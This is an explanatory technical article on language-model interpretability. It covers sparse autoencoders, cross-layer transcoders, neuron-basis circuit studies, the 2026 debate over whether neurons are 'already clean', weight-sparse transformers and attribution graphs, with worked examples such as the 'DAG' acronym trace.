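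| Active concepts | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 | Reading for 4 | Reading for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a concept correctly when it occurs alone. But when concepts 1 and 3 occur together, the network misses both and detects concept 2, which is absent. The arrangement is therefore useful only if most concepts are absent most of the time. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret, because each one helps represent several concepts that have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together.

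### Replacing neurons with features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to recover the separate arrows. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, record the activations at one point in the network, and train the SAE to rebuild them from a few active features. For an activation x it computes

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_pre and b_enc are constants, and g is a non-linear function, traditionally ReLU. The list f has one number per feature and is much longer than x. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most of f at zero. In the two-neuron example, an ideal SAE would have five features, and only the first would be active when concept 1 occurs. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

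An SAE describes the network's state at one point, but not how an MLP layer turned one state into the next. A transcoder imitates the layer by predicting its output from its input, using a few active features that each have a fixed read vector and a fixed write vector. If an earlier feature has write vector c and a later one has read vector w, the strength of their direct link is w · c on every prompt, apart from the effect of normalisation. The prompt determines only how active the earlier feature is. Cross-layer transcoders let a feature write to all later layers.

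Neither tool reproduces the original exactly. The difference x − x̂ is called the error term, and it has no label. If the right answer leads by 3 logits and the features account for 2.4, a fifth of the lead remains unexplained. Circuit evaluations often count the error term as a component of the circuit, so a circuit of features can get a good faithfulness score even though part of it is unreadable.

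The missing part was large in early SAEs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs into a model's residual stream usually made its next-token predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers, which could make the predictions worse still. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the right curve is hard to find. But Bushnaq's reasoning applies to any method that replaces or removes parts of a model. The loss (the usual measure of prediction error) falls very slowly as training compute grows, so a rise that looks small can correspond to a large drop in ability.

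The features also depend on how researchers train the SAE. In a larger SAE, a feature for dogs may split into features for several breeds, which changes the number of parts in a trace even though the model is the same. A problem that is harder to notice is absorption, where a feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. Suppose one feature responds to words that begin with S and another to the word "short". Since "short" always begins with S, the SAE can activate one fewer feature by using the second to represent both the word and its first letter. The first feature then doesn't activate on "short", and someone reading the trace could wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the initial letter.

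SAEs trained on transformers with random weights raise a more basic doubt. These transformers had learned nothing, yet researchers often couldn't distinguish their features from those of trained models using common summary measures, including automated interpretability ratings. One suggested reason is that text already has the structure that SAEs extract, and a random network largely preserves it. Some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but a readable label isn't evidence of that by itself. Researchers have to intervene on the feature to show that the model uses it.

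### Tracing the neurons themselves

SAEs became popular partly because circuits made of neurons seemed to need far too many neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place. Those comparisons used an MLP layer's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used each neuron's activation, before the layer multiplies it by the neuron's write vector.

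The difference is easy to see when only one neuron is active. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the study, each write vector has 4,096 entries. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a write vector of (0.3, −0.1, 0.4, …) changes nearly all 4,096 outputs. Describing this change takes one part in a circuit of neurons but thousands in a circuit of outputs. The network also applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which encourages meaningful quantities to align with neurons during training. It does not apply such a function to each entry of the layer's output.

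The test task was subject-verb agreement, with four kinds of sentence.

| Prompt | Continuation | Counterfactual prompt | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

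For each kind of component, the researchers used 300 pairs of prompts to rank the components and 40 new pairs to test the result. They scored circuits by the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, using mean ablation. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness, because the whole difference remains when they ablate the other components of the same kind. It scores 0 for completeness, because none of the difference remains when they ablate the circuit itself.

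When parts were ranked with integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Ranking with RelP closed this gap and took one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at every token position, and the same neuron at two positions counts as two parts in the study, so the circuit is a tiny fraction of the model.

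The main findings also held when the researchers measured contributions from a baseline of zero instead of using paired prompts, which matters because real text rarely comes with a matching counterfactual. Additional tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the findings. However, the attention heads kept working while the researchers replaced neurons, and the score covered only the choice between two verb forms. Two hundred neurons are enough to determine that choice when the rest of the network supplies everything else, but not to produce the sentence.

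The second case requires an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first find Texas and then Austin. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that carry such steps, including one set that maps a city to its state. Changing these neurons' activations could change the model's answer. Anthropic researchers had earlier found a similar circuit using a cross-layer transcoder, so two different choices of parts gave comparable accounts of the same behaviour. The neuron version needed no auxiliary network and had no error term, but a step still corresponded to a set of neurons rather than a single one.

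### The claim that networks are "already clean"

A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, because 200 polysemantic neurons would still be hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that most neurons are readable and that researchers had misinterpreted the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, helped produce that evidence as a co-author of the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He calls the new essay a working hypothesis.

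On his new reading, the neuron detects a V shape, which pointed ears and the front of a car have in common. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These additional cases matter because almost any two images have something in common, so a shared shape proposed after seeing both is weak evidence of what the neuron detects. The evidence is stronger if that shape correctly predicts the neuron's response to other images.

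Cammarata makes a similar argument about the circuit used to introduce the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the structure this interpretation requires.

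Instead of superposition, he proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new patterns related to earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected an arbitrary mixture. Another neuron, in a large language model, mostly responded to "pr" but also to strings of encoded web addresses. When he decoded them, he found that they contained "pr" words.

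The two explanations differ on what should happen in small networks, where neurons are scarce. Superposition should combine more unrelated things in each neuron, whereas a network that only generalises should use broader categories. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. He reports that small versions had neurons for cars in general, larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car, and the network stayed broadly interpretable at every size. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer, but counts 99 to 100 percent as interpretable in the modernised version, which had the same size and training data. This is his best evidence against superposition, but it concerns an image classifier, and he judged the neurons himself.

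The evidence for language models is more preliminary. In most modern models a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or negative, so the neuron can add its write vector to the stream or subtract it. The essay counts the two signs, or poles, separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles in Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

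Many readers compared this with a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the percentages are not directly comparable, because both the model and the standard had changed. A second audit removes the difference in model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used current AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and found one main meaning for about 70 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons. Sampling 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons gives an uncertainty of about 4 percentage points, but the uncertainty about what counts as one meaning is much larger.

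The rise from 70 percent in GPT-2 XL to 90 percent in Qwen3-32B fits another claim in the essay, that bigger models learn narrower neurons which are easier to recognise. It can't establish that claim, because the two models also differ in architecture and training, and the 90 percent is a share of poles while the 70 percent is a share of neurons.

### Objections and the technical paper

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. When weakly active, the essay's Titanic neuron also responds to stories about other voyages, to steam engines and to other technology of the period. Some of its apparently unrelated activity predicts that the next word will be "boat". Whether this is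 one job or four depends on how broadly the auditor defines a job. Cammarata acknowledges this in a note on the 90 percent figure, and argues that the exact percentage matters less than why different things come to share a neuron.

Nanda's other objection applies even if everyone agrees on the labels. He worries, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Knowing each neuron's main function doesn't reveal what rare combinations do. Nanda's priorities may also explain part of the disagreement. In December 2025 his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific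 safety problems.

Others were harsher. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's, because labelling a neuron explains far less than knowing how it works together with all the others.

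Goodfire's promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-weight model that sends each token to a few of its many experts. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, instead of asking whether its inputs seem related. This meets some of Nanda's criticism. They then grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare tornado mode. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

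A few modes per neuron may be manageable for tracing, because the trace shows what activated the neuron. If earlier neurons for place names activated the Colorado neuron on a given prompt, the reader can rule out the tornado mode.

The paper also tests whether AI-written descriptions predict what neurons do. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Its token-by-token simulations of strong activations reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. It could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These are better tests than judging whether a label sounds right. But random text is easy to rule out when a neuron rarely fires strongly, and a description that lists two unrelated meanings could do as well as one that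 names a single meaning. The scores are therefore better evidence that neurons can be described than that each has a single meaning.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at outputs instead in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. In one of their examples, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B helps to produce "John" on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron has one clear function when judged by its output, but it looks polysemantic when judged by the prompts that activate it, and an automated description of those prompts doesn't mention John. Part of the dispute about polysemanticity may therefore come from describing neurons only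 by their inputs. The study also found that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, most of which represent related concepts, so a readable trace can still be long.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested the neurons on practical tasks, which is closer to the standard Nanda's team prefers. Neurons chosen by their meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

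Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. IBTimes UK reports that it was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Some of the most enthusiastic public reactions came from OpenAI employees. Goodfire's position has also changed. It earlier released an SAE-based tool for Llama 3, described in its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, but had withdrawn support for it by February 2026. Work by outside groups is more valuable for these reasons, though none of them makes the findings wrong.

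### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues also report that a model can do without most of its neurons on any given token. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token and set the others to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

A pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), extended this test in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. They fixed the rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose about twentyfold.

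| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share is consistent with larger models having narrower neurons, each relevant to fewer tokens. But because the count rises, a full account of one prediction still gets longer. These counts are far above the 200 neurons in the agreement circuits of Arora and colleagues because the tests differ. An agreement circuit has to reproduce one choice between two words, with the other neurons set to their averages. Here the model has to predict ordinary text almost as well as before, with everything removed set to zero.

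The group also questions the 7.8 percent figure for Goodfire's own model. That model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. When inneratom-ai also counted the shared expert's neurons, Goodfire's rule kept about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12 percent.

Neurons in experts may also look more selective than they are. Each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it, so a neuron may respond to few kinds of token because it receives few kinds. When inneratom-ai grouped tokens in two other models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token is being routed. It also hasn't tested the 90 percent claim yet, and its results haven't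 been peer-reviewed.

Even if all the neurons were readable, they would cover only the MLP layers, because attention heads and the residual stream have no comparable units. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says he expects researchers to need several tools. He considers MLP layers fairly tractable already, but expects learned groups of directions to work better for the residual stream. For attention, he expects better results from parameter decomposition, which splits the weights themselves into simpler parts.

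### Models built to be decomposed

Developers can also train a network so that its parts are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced almost all of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. An SAE limits how many features are active at once, but any feature may still influence thousands of others. Removing connections leaves fewer routes to trace.

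"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" describes small models trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. For each task, the researchers removed every part of the model the task didn't need. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. At equal prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models were on average about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models.

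The OpenAI researchers estimate that models with sparse connections need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary transformers of the same ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models have a better trade-off, but the researchers hadn't managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned links between the two, to help explain existing networks. Those results were preliminary, and, as with a transcoder, the sparse copy may not compute its answers in the same way as the original.

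Steerling, an eight-billion-weight language model from the startup Guide Labs, constrains only the last stage. Before computing its logits, the model divides its internal state into concepts with labels supplied during training, concepts it learns without those labels, and a remainder. The concepts' contributions to the logits are added together, so direct logit attribution can measure how much each concept added to a token's score. The remainder corresponds to an SAE's error term. But the layers that determine which concepts are active still form an ordinary deep network, so explaining why a concept is active still requires tracing backward through them.

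This constraint reduces capability much less than sparse weights do. Guide Labs reports benchmark scores in the same range as those of open models of similar size trained on several times as much data. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in architecture and training data.

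## Attribution graphs of a language model's computation

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model reached one prediction. Its nodes include the features that were active on the prompt, and each arrow is labeled with how much one node contributed to another. The graph therefore shows intermediate steps as well as which parts mattered. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to build such a graph for any prompt, which they tested mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. They built a copy of the model from more readable parts, traced the copy exactly, and then intervened on the original to check whether the effects matched the graph.

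### The cross-layer transcoder

Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer. Unlike a feature of an ordinary transcoder, it can write to the CLT's imitations of the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. In a model with ten MLP layers, a feature in layer 3 has eight write vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 10.

If x_ℓ is the residual stream entering the MLP at layer ℓ, the features there have the activations

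a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)

Each row of the encoder table W_enc,ℓ is one feature's read vector. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The decoder tables W_dec hold the write vectors, and the imitated output of layer ℓ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ_ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec,k→ℓ · a_k

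Training adjusts both sets of tables to minimise

sum over layers of |ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ|² + λ · sum over features of tanh(c · |d_i| · a_i)

Here y_ℓ is the true MLP output, and d_i is all of feature i's write vectors joined end to end. The first sum rewards accuracy, and the second rewards using few features. Because tanh rises quickly from 0 and levels off at 1, the second sum roughly counts the active features. λ sets the balance between the two sums, and c sets how soon the penalty levels off.

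The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and an average of 88 were active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent.

Graphs are shorter with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features write to many layers. Successive layers of a transformer often strengthen the same information, and per-layer transcoders represent it again each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven features for Copenhagen, while the CLT needed Copenhagen features only in the first layer. In graphs of a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

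### A copy that matches on one prompt

The model can still run from input to output when the CLT replaces every MLP layer. With the largest CLT, the 18-layer model's top token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had kept only prompts on which the original predicted the right token with less than 80 percent confidence. This removed easy tokens, so the figure probably understates agreement on ordinary text. But errors in early layers change the input to later features and grow from layer to layer, and a copy that often gives a different answer can't be used to explain the original's answer.

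The researchers therefore built a local replacement model for each prompt. They ran the original model once and made three corrections to the copy:

- Every attention head uses the attention pattern it had in the original run.
- Every normalisation step divides by the same number as in the original run.
- At each layer and token position, the copy adds the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's imitation.

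This difference is the transcoder's error term, and it appears in the graph as an error node. The error node affects later nodes but has no incoming arrows, so tracing stops there.

On this one prompt, the local replacement model exactly reproduces all of the original model's activations and logits. This isn't evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoder misses, so even a useless transcoder would produce an exact match.

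### Why the edges add up

The graph has nodes for the prompt's token embeddings, the active features at each position, the errors, and the most likely output tokens. The arrow from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the source's activation. The virtual weight w(s → t) is the amount by which the target's input rises when the source's activation rises by 1. To obtain it, the researchers multiply the source's write vectors by the target's read vector along every route between them and add the results. Some routes stay in the residual stream at one position, and others pass through attention heads to later positions. With its pattern fixed, a head only multiplies what it carries by constant numbers. Routes through other features don't count here, because the graph shows them as several arrows.

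Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.5 and four sources:

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier feature at the same token | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feature at an earlier token, through an attention head | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Token embedding | – | – | 0.8 |
| Error node | – | – | −0.3 |

The edges add up to 2.1, exactly the feature's input. The researchers have replaced or fixed every non-linear step between the sources and the target, so the input is a weighted sum. The sum exceeds the threshold, so JumpReLU passes it on unchanged, and the edges also add up to the feature's activation.

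The threshold still makes features behave like the AND unit. Removing the first source would lower the input to 1.1, below the threshold of 1.5, so the activation would fall from 2.1 to 0 even though that source's edge is only 1.0. Like other attributions that satisfy conservation, the edges don't predict the effect of removing a source.

One backward pass computes all the edges into a target node. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes starting the pass at the target and treating the non-linear steps as constants. Multiplying the gradient at each earlier location by what a source wrote there gives that source's edge. The software then repeats this for every other target in the graph.

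This exactness applies only to the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. Changing a feature in the original model could also change attention patterns, normalisation and the part of the MLP output that the CLT missed, all of which the local replacement model holds constant. The CLT may also reach the same MLP outputs by different steps from those in the original model.

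### Pruning and scoring a graph

Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to keep, the researchers ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those entering each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the table of these proportions, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

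where I is the identity matrix. Suppose an output token gets 60 percent of its input from feature P and 40 percent from feature Q, and feature R supplies half of P's input and a quarter of Q's. R's influence on the output is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, although no arrow joins them directly.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold, while the graph explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and the choice greatly affects how much there is to read. The next table compares four thresholds on one acronym prompt.

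| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

This completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from readable sources instead of error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. After pruning, the removed nodes count as errors too. The replacement score is stricter, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it as the fraction of influence from the token embeddings to the output that passes only through non-error nodes. The completeness of a circuit is a different measure, which concerns what happens when researchers remove the circuit.

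Path length affects the replacement score much more than the completeness score. If readable sources supply 80 percent of every node's input, the completeness score is 0.8 regardless of path length. But the share of influence that can be traced back without reaching an error is 0.8², or 64 percent, over two steps and 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, over four. On one prompt the researchers used as an example, the CLT and the per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

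Later transcoders score higher. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* lets the number of active features vary from layer to layer. On 100 prompts, this gave small gains of 0.04 in replacement score and 0.008 in completeness score over a fixed number per layer, with the same total of 360 active features per token.

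Averages can hide prompts that the method can't explain at all. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in which the letters and capitals were scrambled, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

A high score on either measure shows only that the error nodes are small. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore classes the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction. It argues that changing a replacement model should also have the same effect as changing the original in the same way, which only interventions can establish.

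### How the model wrote "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. "DAG" is a single token, so the model had to combine the initials of three words in one prediction.

The pruned graph contained many features with nearly the same role. For example, three features were active on "Digital", each of which responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered here, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers merged such features into groups they call supernodes. They did this by hand because no automatic method they tried produced all the groupings they needed. Some grouping seems unavoidable with these transcoders, since in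 a set of twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.

After grouping, the graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". In each path, features for the word activate features that promote the word's first letter in the correct position of the acronym. The researchers labelled these "say D_", "say _A" and so on. Further groups, "say DA_" and "say DAG", combine the letters and raise the logit of "DAG". The word features also have direct edges to the logit, and features that detect an acronym in progress contribute.

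"National" has almost no influence in the graph. That makes sense because the prompt already contains the N, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph couldn't show that effect.

### Checking the graph against the original model

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of every activation in a supernode, putting the reversed values into the original model, and measuring how later supernodes and the output changed. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as expected from the graph.

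Reversing "say _A" barely changed the answer. This supernode contains one feature, compared with six for "say D_", and it acts through "say DA_". The answer changed only when the researchers multiplied its activation by −5. They often needed changes this large, and they suggest that their interventions capture only part of a mechanism even when the graph describes it correctly.

The same model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph for this prompt has one path from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from Jordan's name to basketball. Suppressing the supernode at the start of either path greatly reduced the answer's logit but had a smaller effect on the other supernode. This supports the claim that the two paths run in parallel.

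Some of this agreement was almost guaranteed. An intervention on feature A adds A's write vectors to the stream, and the edge from A to B comes from multiplying those same vectors by B's read vector. With attention patterns fixed in both cases, B's response must roughly match the edge. A more meaningful test is whether B's change then affects C and the output as the graph predicts. The researchers also had to choose a range of layers for each change, and they used the range that suppressed the answer most, which favours a positive result.

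They therefore ran broader tests, ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. A feature's total influence on the output predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge or its activation did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly. So a graph is a good guide to which interventions are worth trying, but some of its predictions will be wrong.

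The strictest test made the same change to the stream in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how their later activations moved. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two responses of equal size with a similarity of 0.8 would have an error of 0.4, so the replacement model's response was about the right size and roughly in the right direction. Over more layers, the errors compounded and the sizes diverged badly. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the replacement model keeps normalisation fixed, whereas the original model rescales the stream after a change. Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately, but they did no better on this test and showed signs of doing slightly worse. A single link between nearby layers is therefore more trustworthy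 than a prediction about a change's effects many layers later.

### Why a head attended where it did

A graph built with fixed attention patterns shows what information moved between tokens but not why. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The original method correctly traced this prediction to features for "Sally" on the earlier token, but did not show how the model found that token. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many prompts on which this gap made the graphs essentially useless.

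Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, proposed a way to fill it. The query and the key that a head compares both come from the residual stream, which researchers can write as a sum of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of features:

attention score = sum over pairs (i, j) of a_i · a_j · (v_i · W_QK · v_j) + terms for biases and errors

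Feature i is active at the current position and feature j at the earlier position. Their vectors are v_i and v_j, and the matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. The terms add up exactly to the attention score.

The graph also has to show which heads carried each edge. This is hard with transcoders, because an edge can skip several layers and pass through a different series of heads on each route. If every layer has 12 heads and a residual connection that bypasses them, five layers give 13⁵, or about 370,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each route along an edge then passes through at most one head. But this puts the MLP layers back between the features, so the edges depend on local gradients and lose the linearity that transcoders provided.

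In the "Aunt Sally" case, the important heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. The researchers selected 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads and reduced the aunt-or-uncle features that those heads read on "Sally". The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. When the researchers held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

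The method also explained how the model chose its answer to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. Heads at the end of the prompt attended to the option with active "correct answer" features, and steering experiments supported this account. The researchers could only partly trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the information from the question.

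In another case, the model was asked questions such as whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but it didn't seem to do so.

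The repair is partial because it explains attention scores but not the final attention pattern. Softmax normalizes the scores across all the earlier tokens, so a token can receive high attention because the others scored badly, and a researcher has to look for such cases by hand. Neuronpedia, a website for viewing features and graphs, now supports graphs from the research group OpenMOSS that give attention its own interpretable nodes in Qwen3-1.7B, but the graphs of Draye and colleagues still use fixed attention patterns.

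### Shortcuts in the transcoder

A CLT can also produce the right outputs through steps that the model doesn't take. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case in the Copenhagen example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and they then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT's graph doesn't show this reinforcement.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true mechanism is known. The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1. Its first layer has four neurons:

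e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The sum e + f + g + h is 2 only when both pairs differ, so i is 1 in that case and 0 in all other cases.

The researchers trained a CLT on this model. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but it used eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight detected the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph built from this CLT would show the inputs determining the answer in one step. In the model, the answer depends on e, f, g and h, and the model can't compute it when the link between the layers is cut. Per-layer transcoders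 recovered both steps.

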